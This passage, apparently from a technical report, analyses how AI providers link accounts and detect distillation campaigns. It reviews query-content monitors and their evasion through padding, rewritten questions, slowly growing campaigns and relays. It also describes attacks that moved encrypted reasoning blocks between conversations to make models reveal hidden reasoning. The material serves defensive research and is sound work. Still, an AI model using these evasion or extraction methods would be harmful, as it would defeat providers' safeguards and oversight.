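If two prompts share the same 200 fixed words but each continues with a different 2,000-word document, J falls to about 0.05 and the method almost never finds the pair. Comparing the openings of prompts separately would fix this. Embeddings can help if the actor rewords the template, but they also place different people's prompts on the same subject close together, so an embedding match is weaker evidence of a shared author than 200 identical words.

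A single query can connect an account to a known template. In OpenAI's July case, related prompt patterns led to the cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune. A template can also expose replacement accounts after a ban if the actor keeps using it.

But innocent people share templates too. Everyone who uses the same coding tool may send the same long instructions, and researchers copy prompts from public benchmarks. Counting the accounts that use a template doesn't separate these cases from a campaign. If 15,000 of ten million accounts used one template, and the provider treated that share as the rate among unrelated accounts, the weight would be only 5.8, about the same as for the university network. With this method, the more accounts a campaign used, the less its template would count as evidence. Staff need to check whether the template comes from a public source before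 they decide how much weight to give it.

Encrypted reasoning may also help link accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI sends users an encrypted block containing the model's reasoning, and their software returns it with later requests. In the July campaign, some operators copied a block from one conversation into another. A provider that records which account received each block can connect that account to any other account that submits it. Unrelated users would almost never have the same block, although a relay might move a customer's conversation between accounts for ordinary reasons.

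### Signals that providers report

Providers have used different evidence to link accounts to each other than to identify who runs them. Anthropic gave the most detail in February. OpenAI has described similar work on influence operations, in which people use ChatGPT to write posts for fake social media accounts. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) covers one such group, and a separate OpenAI report connects two others, called "Tech and Tariffs" and "ChatGPT compromise".

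| Case | Signals | What the provider concluded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Shared payment methods, identical patterns, coordinated timing | The accounts worked together |
| DeepSeek | Request metadata | Specific researchers at the company were involved |
| Moonshot | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles | Moonshot was responsible |
| MiniMax | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans | MiniMax was responsible |
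| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Prompts in Simplified Chinese that asked for posts by supposed Americans | The accounts probably came from China |
| "Tech and Tariffs" and "ChatGPT compromise" | Accounts on X that amplified the same posts, in one case within hours of each other | The two groups were probably part of one operation |

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and timing, which linked them to one another. Moonshot's campaign used varied accounts and access routes, but Anthropic still traced it through metadata. In the influence cases, OpenAI could also use evidence from outside its service, because the operators published what ChatGPT wrote. Someone who copies a model doesn't need to publish its answers, though a product launch may reveal something about the timing of the copying.

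Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence when it linked part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Publishing the exact signals would help others judge the claim, but it would also show the actor what to change.

### When the links mislead

Shared internet addresses complicate linking because the number of people behind them varies widely. Cao and colleagues found that, on one day at Facebook, most addresses had fewer than 100 users but a few had more than 100,000. On the ten-million-account service in the example, a shared address with 100 accounts would give a weight of 10.8, and one with 100,000 would give only 3.9. A rule that linked every pair of accounts with the same address would merge all 100,000 accounts.

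Resellers are harder to deal with because the links between their accounts are real. One company may have opened all the accounts with the same cards and servers, but the queries come from its customers. One way to separate the customers is to split the graph of accounts where the links are weakest. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) does this with accounts that review apps on Google Play. Its algorithm repeatedly cuts the graph where the edges between two parts have the least total weight, as long as both parts are denser than the whole. Each remaining group may belong to a different paid reviewer.

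A provider could try this on a reseller's accounts, using templates instead of cards as edges. It wouldn't work if one account carried several customers' requests, because cutting the graph can only put the whole account in one group. In that case, the provider would have to make each conversation a node.

Stolen credentials lead to a more serious mistake. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals took AI API keys from a company's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Payment records for that key would identify its rightful owner. If the provider linked accounts by card alone, it could also treat the owner's other accounts as part of the attack.

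When an aggregator strips out user metadata, the text of the prompts may be all that connects one customer's requests.

A provider also can't see links to accounts on other services. If an actor has 30 accounts divided equally among three providers, there are 435 pairs of accounts, but each provider can check only 45 of them for links. Unless the providers share information, together they can check only 135 pairs, or 31 per cent.

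### Sharing indicators between providers

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator is a detail, such as an address or a template, that another company can search for in its own logs. In some of Anthropic's February cases, industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic identify the companies. OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign through the Frontier Model Forum and government channels, according to Tom's Hardware. It also worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts whose activity passed through their services.

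In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House previewed steps to help companies defend themselves against distillation, according to CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank.

An actor can change an internet address in minutes, so a shared list of addresses soon goes out of date. A template can last longer, but it may contain an innocent customer's text. Card numbers are strong evidence but very sensitive. Hashing gives them limited protection, because anyone who knows which bank issued a card may have only about a billion possible numbers to try. Providers could use a hash that depends on a secret key, but they would all need the same key to compare results.

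Sharing indicators between providers can also spread mistakes. If one provider lists a university's address as malicious, others may restrict its students too. A second provider that flags an account because of that list hasn't independently confirmed anything, so companies need to record where each indicator came from.

### What identity checks do to the price of an account

A provider can also make accounts more expensive to obtain. If an account costs c dollars and sends q queries before the provider closes it, the account adds c/q dollars to the cost of each query, so the price matters most to actors who send few queries from each account.

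Suppose, for illustration, that an account costs $10. In the campaign that Anthropic described in its letter about Alibaba, each account sent an average of about 1,150 queries, so the accounts needed for a million queries would cost about $8,700. At four requests per account, as in OpenAI's July case, the accounts for a million requests would cost $2.5 million, though OpenAI's users may have sent other useful requests, which would lower that figure.

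Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says actors used most often to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI also tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign. Neither company has said how much these changes raised the price of an account.

Identity checks at sign-up don't stop attackers from later taking over real people's accounts. Cao and colleagues report that when Facebook's staff classified a sample of the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught installing malicious apps, only 28.6 per cent were fake. Attackers had taken over another 42.9 per cent with malware and 21.4 per cent by deceiving their owners. The mix may differ on AI services, but Anthropic's stolen API key shows that they have the same weakness.

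Resellers also reduce the effect of higher prices, because they can split the cost of an account among many customers. If ten customers share a $10 account, each pays $1 towards it.

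## Finding a campaign from the content of queries alone

A careful actor might leave none of the links described so far and keep each account about as busy as a typical user's. The provider would then have only the text of the queries to work from. An actor copying one skill has to ask about it far more often than ordinary users do, and the provider may see the excess when it looks at many accounts together. But ordinary users also send similar queries, so the provider needs to know how much similarity to expect without a campaign.

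### Comparing pooled traffic with ordinary traffic

The detector by Liu, Guo and Dong ignores who sent each query, so a provider can apply it to the pooled traffic of many accounts as easily as to one. Its measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the embeddings in a window of recent queries with those in a reference set of ordinary ones:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

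Here x and x′ are two different queries from the window, y and y′ are two different queries from the reference set, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 for identical embeddings towards 0 for distant ones. MMD² is close to zero when the window resembles ordinary traffic.

Ordinary queries in the window dilute the signal quickly. If a campaign makes up a share s of the window, the expected MMD² is s² times what it would be for the campaign alone. A campaign that makes up 10 per cent of the window produces 1/100 of the signal, and one that makes up 5 per cent produces 1/400. Liu, Guo and Dong measured this effect with windows of 1,500 queries.

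| Campaign's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector's threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores from comparing ordinary batches with each other. That would normally produce false alarms in about 5 per cent of windows. The measured rate was much lower, probably because the detector averages 20 comparisons for each new window, which makes its scores less noisy than those used to set the threshold.

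Larger windows improve detection. In tests on some of the data, increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised detection of a campaign making up 5 per cent of queries from 1.2 to 74.4 per cent. But 5 per cent is an enormous share of a big service's traffic. Alibaba's campaign had nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day, equal to about 0.1 per cent of the messages ChatGPT handled each day in 2025. A campaign with that share of traffic would leave about a millionth of the signal.

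The reference set also has to be free of campaign queries. When 1 per cent of it came from the campaign, detection of campaigns that made up 5 per cent of a window fell from about 60 to 31 per cent. When 5 per cent did, the detector in effect treated a small campaign as normal, flagging almost none of the windows with a 5 per cent campaign and 63 per cent of the windows with no campaign.

Liu, Guo and Dong then simulated an attacker who used more ordinary-looking queries to copy a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Detection at a 5 per cent share fell from 84 to 70 per cent, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76 to 67 per cent. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the copy's advantage over guessing shrank by roughly a third.

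### Testing accounts in pairs

An alarm about pooled traffic doesn't identify the accounts responsible. *FDINet*, which protects image classifiers, tests pairs of accounts instead. Queries that come from the same extraction method tend to lie at similar distances from the model's training images, so the method compares the two accounts' average distances with a t-test:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) ÷ (s·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

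Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation within the accounts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of measurements. If the p-value is above 0.05, the test has found no clear difference, and *FDINet* classifies the accounts as colluding.

This reverses the usual logic of a t-test, and it can wrongly flag unrelated accounts as colluding when they send few queries. Suppose the means of two unrelated accounts differ by half a standard deviation. With 50,000 measurements from each, t is about 79 and the method correctly separates them. With 30 from each, t is about 1.9 and the p-value is just above 0.05, so the method would classify them as colluding.

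The experiment used 50,000 queries per client, so this problem didn't arise. It simulated a platform with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 colluded in each attack. The reported accuracy was more than 91 per cent. If that figure covers all 4,950 pairs of clients and there was one attack involving 20 clients, a detector that labelled every pair innocent would have scored 96 per cent. The method also had trouble separating two attacks that drew on the same collection of photographs, so it could mistake two actors for one.

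An attacker who evaded *FDINet* by adding ordinary images needed 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. But a client that sends 50,000 queries is already conspicuous, and the accounts in several reported campaigns each sent only a handful a day.

### Looking for accounts that deviate together

Khilar built a monitor for accounts like these. Each week, it checks all of a service's active accounts for a group whose queries differ from ordinary traffic in the same way. It works in five steps.

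1. The monitor turns each query into an embedding and summarises each account in a topic fingerprint of a few hundred numbers. For each number, it lays a wave pattern across the space of embeddings and adds up the wave's height at every query. Queries on one subject lie close together and add up, while scattered queries largely cancel out.
2. It compares the fingerprint f with the previous four weeks of traffic. If the account sent n queries and an ordinary query contributes μ on average, the account's deviation is

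   y = W·(f − n·μ) ÷ √n,

   where W rescales the numbers so that ordinary variation is the same in every direction. An account that follows last month's mix of subjects has only a random deviation, however popular those subjects are.
3. It multiplies the deviations of every two accounts to fill a matrix with one row and one column per account. An entry is large if both accounts deviate strongly in the same direction.
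4. It finds the matrix's top eigenvector, a list of weights that picks out the strongest pattern the accounts share. The smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight becomes the suspect group.
5. It scores the group by how concentrated its queries are on a broad subject compared with how concentrated they are on near-identical texts. If the score is above a threshold, it raises an alarm.

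The monitor detects groups of users who ask about a subject that other users rarely mention, whatever their reason. Khilar designed the score in the last step to detect generated training questions, which cover a subject without repeating each other, but that is not why it works. The monitor caught campaigns of human-written questions slightly more often than campaigns of generated ones, and it still worked when the questions were rephrasings of each other.

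### Why ordinary text hides a campaign from one matrix but not another

Mixing ordinary prompts into a campaign's accounts, which Khilar calls padding, reduces each account's deviation. On the weeks Khilar used for development, padding half of the queries cut detection from 85 per cent to between 21 and 24 per cent.

Suppose 50 colluding accounts each deviate towards mathematics by a length of 2, and one student who asks only about chemistry deviates by 10 in another direction. The strength of a pattern in the matrix is the sum of the squared lengths behind it, so mathematics has a strength of 50 × 2² = 200 and chemistry has 10² = 100, and the monitor picks the campaign. If padding halves the colluders' deviations, the strength of mathematics falls to 50 × 1² = 50 and the monitor picks the student instead.

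The student's 100 comes entirely from the diagonal of the matrix, where each account is multiplied by itself. Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, deletes these terms and scales every deviation to a length of 1. It also subtracts the week's average deviation, which removes news and other trends that affect everybody. The student now contributes nothing, because no other account deviates towards chemistry. The colluders have a strength of 49 with or without padding, because each one matches 49 others.

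Real deviations also contain random variation, which matters more when padding has shrunk the part that the colluders share, so hollowing only partly counters padding. With strict thresholds on the development weeks, the hollowed monitor caught 46 to 48 per cent of padded campaigns, while the original caught at most 2 per cent.

### Setting the threshold from whole weeks

A common way to set a threshold is to shuffle the data so that any coordination disappears, then see what scores arise by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) does this for social media. Two accounts may share the same posts only because those posts are popular, so the paper uses shuffled data to work out how surprising each similarity is.

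Khilar argues that a query monitor shouldn't base its threshold on shuffled data, because shuffling also breaks up groups of ordinary users. Students in a class with the same homework send similar queries for an innocent reason. No such class exists in the shuffled data, so a threshold based on it would make every real class look suspicious.

Khilar's monitor instead calculates its score for whole past weeks of queries, including those from homework and company scripts, and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. It also keeps updating the threshold, because users' habits change. Thresholds set on the early weeks of the data produced false alarms in 12 per cent of later weeks, against a target of 1 per cent.

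### The benign-coordination barrier

Benign coordination is similarity among ordinary users' queries that arises without a campaign. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group in a week will always find one, even when there is no campaign. To set off an alarm, a campaign has to score above the level that the most distinctive group of ordinary users stays below in nearly every week. Khilar calls that level the benign-coordination barrier. It depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign.

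A single tight cluster of ordinary users can hide a campaign. In Khilar's simulation with 100 accounts querying an image classifier, adding one such cluster reduced detection from 100 per cent to zero.

Sometimes an innocent group behaves exactly as a campaign would. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of campaign-free weeks, independently of everything else that happens in them. Let β be the chance that a monitor raises an alarm when there is a campaign. The monitor can't tell the innocent group from a campaign, so it also raises an alarm with probability β in the weeks when that group appears. Those weeks alone produce a false-alarm rate of π·β. If the provider allows a rate of at most α, then π·β can't exceed α, so

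β ≤ α/π.

With α at 1 per cent and π at 10 per cent, the monitor can catch at most 10 per cent of campaigns. In 1,000 campaign-free weeks, 100 would contain the innocent group, but the provider allows only 10 false alarms. Even if all 10 occurred in those 100 weeks, the monitor would flag only a tenth of those weeks.

This limit applies to every possible test that uses only the queries. A provider can raise the limit by accepting more false alarms. Catching 90 per cent of campaigns would mean false alarms in at least 9 per cent of weeks, or about five a year, which one reviewer could probably handle. But if groups like this appear every week, π is 1 and the monitor can do no better than raising alarms at random.

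### The test on weeks the monitor had not seen

Khilar tested the monitor on WildChat, treating each hashed internet address as an account. Each simulated campaign replaced 50 ordinary accounts with its own, which again sent about 1,640 queries a week in total. The monitor's design had changed repeatedly in response to results on the development weeks, so Khilar then froze the design and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

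The table shows three versions. The multi-group version uses the hollowed matrix but scores up to 20 groups a week instead of one.

| What the 50 accounts sent | Original monitor | Hollowed monitor | Multi-group monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no campaign, so alarms are false) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Questions from a mathematics data set | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half mathematics questions, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
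| Real users' prompts, with more mathematics than usual | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts chosen at random | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Further runs used different random campaigns, another embedding model and larger groups of accounts. Across these runs, the three versions caught unpadded campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks. Only the hollowed monitor still worked against padded campaigns, catching them in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks. The multi-group version needs a higher threshold because the highest score among 20 innocent groups will usually exceed that of a single group.

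The campaign that used real users' prompts is in theory the hardest to detect, because raising the share of real mathematics prompts changes ordinary traffic less than any other way of reaching the same share of mathematics. No version of the detector caught it in more than 4 per cent of weeks, barely above the false-alarm rate.

An alarm is a starting point for an investigation. When the original monitor raised an alarm on the development weeks, at least 94 per cent of the accounts in its suspect group were colluders, but the group contained only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts, or 6 to 15 accounts in a campaign of 50.

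These results are encouraging, but the test was much easier than a provider's task would be. Colluders made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in each test, while 50 colluding accounts would be 0.05 per cent of a service with 100,000. The data came from consumer chat, but many of the busiest accounts on commercial services use an API. Khilar also left out the least active accounts, where a patient actor could hide. All the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks, so the 2 per cent rate is uncertain.

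The study is a preprint by one independent researcher. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the results of all of them, including the 74 that failed. This makes selective reporting less likely, though no outsider recorded when Khilar made the predictions.

### What hiding costs the copy

A campaign that nobody detects may still fail if its queries are poor training data. To measure this, Khilar trained a small language model with 360 million parameters on the answers each campaign would have collected, then tested it on 400 school mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved 3.5 per cent of them.

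| Campaign of 3,000 queries | Gain in percentage points | Share of the unpadded campaign's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions from a data set | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half mathematics questions, half ordinary prompts | 7.6 | 73% |
| Mathematics questions rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | 42% |
| Real users' prompts, with more mathematics than usual | 2.2 | 21% |

The last two campaigns evaded every version of the monitor, although Khilar tested the rewritten questions only on the development weeks. No campaign that evaded every version kept more than 42 per cent of the gain. Padding reduced the copy's gain about as much as leaving out the padded queries would have, because the ordinary prompts did not improve its mathematics.

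The rewritten questions did best among the undetected campaigns, but they were hard to produce. Khilar had a small language model rewrite 5,000 problems in the style of WildChat users, and a classifier accepted only 7.9 per cent of the results as real users' messages. A stronger model might rewrite them much more convincingly, which would weaken the trade-off between stealth and copied ability.

The differences are also small. A gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more problems solved out of 400, and a gain of 2.2 points is about nine. Chance could easily account for the gap between the two gains.

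The trade-off disappeared when the copy already had most of the skill. Another model, with 500 million parameters, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics queries and no more from 900, apparently because it only needed to learn how to present its answers. Padded campaigns helped it just as much. An attacker could send those 100 queries from 50 accounts, two from each, and no detector of this kind could find them. Companies that already train strong models may be in this position for some skills, so the 42 per cent figure may not apply to them.

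A weekly monitor can also detect a campaign too late. By the end of the first week, when the hollowed monitor typically raised its alarm, the unpadded campaign had sent 1,640 queries and the 360-million-parameter model had gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 it gained from 10,000 queries. Accumulating evidence over several weeks, as a sequential test does, reduces false alarms but gives the actor even more time.

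In theory, actors who hide useful queries among ordinary ones face a stricter limit. The number they can add without standing out grows only with the square root of their total queries, because the random variation in ordinary traffic grows at the same rate. About 1.5 per cent of WildChat prompts were in the mathematics region that Khilar defined. Over 12 weeks, the campaign's accounts would send about 19,700 queries, and about 290 of these would be mathematics if the accounts followed the ordinary mix. The actor could add only about 51 more mathematics queries without standing out, and doubling that number would require four times as many total queries.

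This limit assumes a perfect monitor that is given the accounts to watch. A real monitor has to find those accounts among everyone else's, so actors can do more without being detected.

### Where the monitor fails

Khilar found no usable detector when colluders made up 2.5 per cent of accounts or less. Each version either missed most campaigns or raised too many false alarms. Reported campaigns would usually make up less than 2.5 per cent of a service's accounts. Even the nearly 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba would be about 0.25 per cent of the accounts on a service with ten million.

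The main difficulty was choosing which accounts to examine. In one experiment, Khilar kept the campaign the same and enlarged the population by combining accounts from different weeks. As the colluders' share fell from 20 to 0.5 per cent, the original monitor's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. The colluders' score stayed above the threshold throughout, so the monitor would have raised an alarm if it had examined them, but it picked groups of ordinary users instead.

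The multi-group monitor found 93 to 100 per cent of unpadded campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts. But Khilar set its threshold using the test data, which a provider can't do in practice. With a threshold based on past data, the lowest false-alarm rate was 5 per cent, and the monitor found only 3 to 10 per cent of padded campaigns.

A campaign that grows slowly causes a different problem, because its early traffic becomes part of the history that sets the threshold. When a campaign built up over eight weeks, the hollowed monitor's detection rate on the later weeks fell from 98 to 32 per cent, and the multi-group monitor's fell from 89 per cent to zero. A long history gives little protection, because the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, and a campaign's high scores can set it once they make up more than 1 per cent of the history. With 50 weeks of data, a single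 contaminated week makes up 2 per cent.

Khilar advises providers to keep an old, frozen set of reference data as well as the current one. In one test, this raised the original monitor's detection rate for a slowly growing campaign from 12 to 44 per cent, but the false alarm rate rose to 5.2 per cent.

Even with hollowing, the monitor still raises false alarms about customers who run benchmarks. In the test on later weeks, it flagged every innocent group that worked through mathematics problems from ten accounts, and 34 per cent of those that used three accounts. A human reviewer might be able to clear these groups by asking the customer.

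Relays may be impossible to detect from queries alone. A relay such as the one Anthropic linked to Moonshot forwards real people's requests, so it doesn't run out of natural prompts. If each of its accounts behaves exactly like an ordinary user's, the α/π limit applies. Some relays may still be detectable because they mix several people's conversations in one account or forward only the most valuable requests. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so it isn't clear how often these patterns would help.

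### Using content together with other evidence

The monitor is more useful when a provider has already linked part of a campaign by other means. Khilar started with 30 per cent of the colluders and searched the hollowed matrix for the accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. The experiment assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, which it usually wouldn't.

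After a content alarm flags a few accounts, the timing of their requests can also help show whether one program is distributing work among them. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looks for signs of this using only the times when each request arrives and its answer ends.

Suppose eight processes share 40 accounts, and each process sends a new request as soon as it receives an answer. The busy accounts keep changing, but there are always eight of them. If 40 independent people were each busy a fifth of the time, the average would also be eight, but the number would vary from moment to moment. The method measures this with

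R = variance of the number of busy accounts ÷ sum of the accounts' separate variances.

Each account's variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and these variances sum to 6.4. For independent people, the variance of the total is also 6.4, so R is 1. The total for the eight processes never changes, so its variance is 0 and R is 0. Real programs pause between requests, so their R would be between 0 and 1.

Khilar started with a fifth of a simulated campaign's accounts and ranked all other accounts by how closely their timing was connected to that of the starting accounts. Within 20 minutes, the AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for several kinds of software, including in tests among thousands of real accounts. The method also found two apparent relays in real traffic, with 46 and 56 accounts. It can't detect a campaign in which each process always uses the same account, or distinguish a campaign from a company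 that spreads its work over several keys.

### Slowing accounts at random

All of these methods compare current traffic with what the provider believes is normal. Khilar also proposes an experiment that doesn't depend on past traffic.

1. The provider chooses a flagged group of accounts and a separate group of similar accounts to watch.
2. Each week, it tosses a coin to decide whether to slow the flagged group down.
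3. After 12 weeks, it compares how much the watched accounts sent in the weeks when it slowed the flagged group and in the other weeks.
4. It calculates the same difference for every other schedule that the coin could have produced.

If the two groups are unrelated, the coin tosses have no effect on the watched accounts, and the real schedule should look like any other. If one actor moves work from the flagged accounts to the watched ones, traffic on the watched accounts should rise in the weeks when the provider slows the flagged group.

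There are 4,094 possible schedules for 12 weeks, excluding the two in which every week is the same. If 20 of them, including the real one, give a difference at least as large as the real schedule does, the p-value is 20/4,094, or about 0.5 per cent. Because the provider tosses the coin itself, an actor can't influence this calculation by building up traffic slowly beforehand.

In simulations with WildChat traffic, the test detected the campaign every time the actor moved its work and the flagged group held about half of the actor's accounts. The test missed campaigns that didn't move their work, but those campaigns lost 40 per cent of their capacity. In 120 runs in which the watched accounts didn't react, the test gave one false result at the 1 per cent level.

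The test takes three months, though, and some campaigns would finish in days. It would also slow innocent customers. Khilar estimates 16 to 42 legitimate accounts slowed for each campaign detected, if the multi-group monitor is used to select accounts. And a positive result proves only that the accounts share work. When an innocent team of 20 accounts moved its jobs to colleagues' accounts during a slowdown, as many companies' software does automatically, the test flagged the team in 82 to 98 per cent of runs.

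## What providers do after a flag, and what it costs ordinary users

After a detector flags an account, the provider can keep watching it, slow it down, ask its owner to identify themselves, give it a weaker model, have someone read its queries, or close it. Each of these steps also affects innocent customers, since the detector in the earlier base-rate example flagged about ten innocent accounts for every adversarial one. Some newer defences change how the model answers all users, so they rely less on identifying the right accounts.

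### When a response is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a flagged account is adversarial. If a response does G worth of good against a prober and L worth of harm to an innocent customer, it does more good than harm on average when

p·G > (1 − p)·L, or p > L/(G + L).

When 9 per cent of flags are correct, a response is worthwhile only if it does about ten times as much good against a prober as harm to an innocent customer. If a second check raises that share to 90 per cent, the response can be worthwhile even when the harm is almost nine times the good. A provider can therefore log an account more closely on weak evidence, but needs much stronger evidence to suspend one.

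The benefit of a suspension depends on how quickly the actor can replace the account. Suppose an account works for a week before the provider closes it, and the actor needs six hours to set up another. The actor loses six hours in every 174, or 3.4 per cent of its capacity. If the provider closes accounts after a day, the loss rises to 20 per cent. Replacement within hours is realistic, since Just Security reported it for accounts that Anthropic banned. An innocent customer usually has no spare account, so a week-long appeal means a week without access.

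### From closer logging to suspension

| Response | What an actor loses | What a wrongly flagged customer loses | How soon an actor can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Some secrecy | Some privacy | No need until the provider acts |
| Slower service | Time | Time, and perhaps a working product | At once, with spare accounts |
| Identity or business check | Money and anonymity | Time, personal data, and access if they lack documents | Quickly, with accounts that have already passed |
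| Weaker model or less reasoning | Quality of the training data | Quality of the answers | Once it notices the change |
| Human review | Nothing until the reviewer decides | Privacy | No need until the provider acts |
| Suspension | The account | Access to the service | Within hours in Anthropic's cases |

Closer logging can mean running more detectors on an account or keeping its text longer than usual. Neither is simple for customers with zero data retention.

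Slowing an account works best against an actor that has no other way to send queries. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say the campaigns they studied switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* describes these operators' choice of route as a matter of pricing. Slower service would then be another factor in the software's choice of route, but a small business whose product depends on one API key may have no alternative.

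The agencies' recommendations include stronger identity verification, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These checks raise the price of an account and burden honest customers unevenly. A new company with no trading history may struggle to prove that it is genuine, while someone using an established company's stolen credentials won't have to.

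Human review is the only step in the table that can correct a detector's mistakes. It also exposes the customer's queries to a stranger, and those queries may include a patient's history or a client's legal problem. The provider can limit this by showing reviewers only the flagged queries, but reviewers may then miss a harmless explanation elsewhere in the conversation.

Providers suspend some accounts and only restrict others. OpenAI did both to fraudulent accounts after the July campaign, according to The Tribune. At the scale OpenAI later described, even rare mistakes would affect many customers. If it suspended 10,000 accounts in a week, 1 per cent of them by mistake, 100 customers would wrongly lose access.

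### Giving suspects worse answers in secret

The US agencies also want providers to make copied answers less useful. Help Net Security lists several ways to do this. A provider can vary its answers, limit how much the model reasons, have it reach correct conclusions by different steps, or make its style inconsistent. The provider can also send suspected operators to a less capable model without telling them.

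Accounts of the advisory differ on how much evidence a provider should have before changing its answers. The advisory's summary recommends subtle changes for "suspected malicious distillation attempts". *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes secret changes for requests that the provider is highly confident are malicious. Help Net Security reports milder measures for suspected campaigns and secret changes for confirmed ones. If providers acted on suspicion alone and only 9 per cent of flags were correct, most of the people who got worse answers would be innocent.

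*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) gives an example of an inconsistent style. One of its instructions tells the model to discuss an unrelated subject, such as marine biology or music theory, then drop it and solve the user's problem correctly. An innocent user would still get the right answer but would have to read past the digression and, on most APIs, pay for it.

Actors may notice a weaker model sooner than ordinary users do. The agencies say Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. If the usual model answers 90 per cent of a set of test questions correctly and the weaker one 80 per cent, about 130 questions are enough to tell them apart with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. An actor collecting answers in bulk can easily run such a test, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy dispute doesn't know the right answer and can't check.

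Secret downgrades would be especially harmful to people who test models. Khilar's monitor flagged every simulated group that ran a mathematics benchmark from ten accounts. If a provider then switched those accounts to a weaker model, the testers would publish results for the wrong model. They also couldn't appeal, because they wouldn't know about the switch.

The benefit is uncertain too. Libon and colleagues studied antidistillation sampling, which alters a model's answers to make them worse training data, and found that its apparent success depended on which attacker they assumed. They warn that vague assumptions can create a false sense of security, particularly when a company relies on such a defence to show it complies with regulations.

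### Protecting hidden reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning helps protect it from being copied by any account, including those no detector has flagged. In *DistillGuard*'s tests, a copy trained on answers without the chain of thought scored 31.4 per cent in mathematics, compared with 67.8 per cent when the reasoning was included, but its ability to write code didn't suffer. OpenAI's experiments gave less consistent results, though the copies trained without the exact reasoning were still given summaries of it.

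OpenAI's models sometimes need their earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. According to Tom's Hardware, the customer's software holds that reasoning in encrypted blocks so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. But customers can move the blocks between conversations, and in July operators did this and asked a model to write out the reasoning from the other conversation.

Independent researchers testing a related method gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks.

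*OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the protections in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026.

1. OpenAI trained the models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning.
2. Classifiers check prompts for such attempts and answers for leaks.
3. The API ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it.
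4. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning.

OpenAI tested these protections with automated attackers that adapted as they went.

| What the attacker tried to recover | Success against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

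If these rates applied to each attempt, collecting 1,000 pieces of reasoning from earlier requests would have taken about 1,850 attempts before and would take 500,000 now. That is still far fewer than the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, but nearly all the attempts would fail, giving OpenAI many more chances to notice them.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and OKdiario reports that the attacks came from six models. An average can hide one method that works much more often than the rest. In Anthropic's September report, one company tested more than 12,000 requests to find such methods and reused the ones that worked. Protection may also vary between services. OpenAI has applied some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, but after the July campaign it still had to bring models hosted by its partners up to the same standard.

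The effect on most customers is probably small. Someone who edits an earlier message loses the reasoning that followed, so the model may have to work through the problem again. A business that switches a conversation to an older, cheaper model also loses the earlier reasoning. OpenAI also holds back streamed text that might expose reasoning, which could delay an answer for a student who only asked to see the working.

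### Leading copiers to useless knowledge

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong propose a defense called Knowledge Trap that wastes an attacker's queries. It targets automated attackers that choose their next question from subjects mentioned in the last answer. The planted material is true but of little use to a copied model. In medicine, for example, it includes humoral pathology, the old theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes disease.

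1. The provider prepares 1,500 questions and answers about obscure subjects in a field. It trains a test model on candidate subjects and discards any that improve its performance by more than two percentage points.
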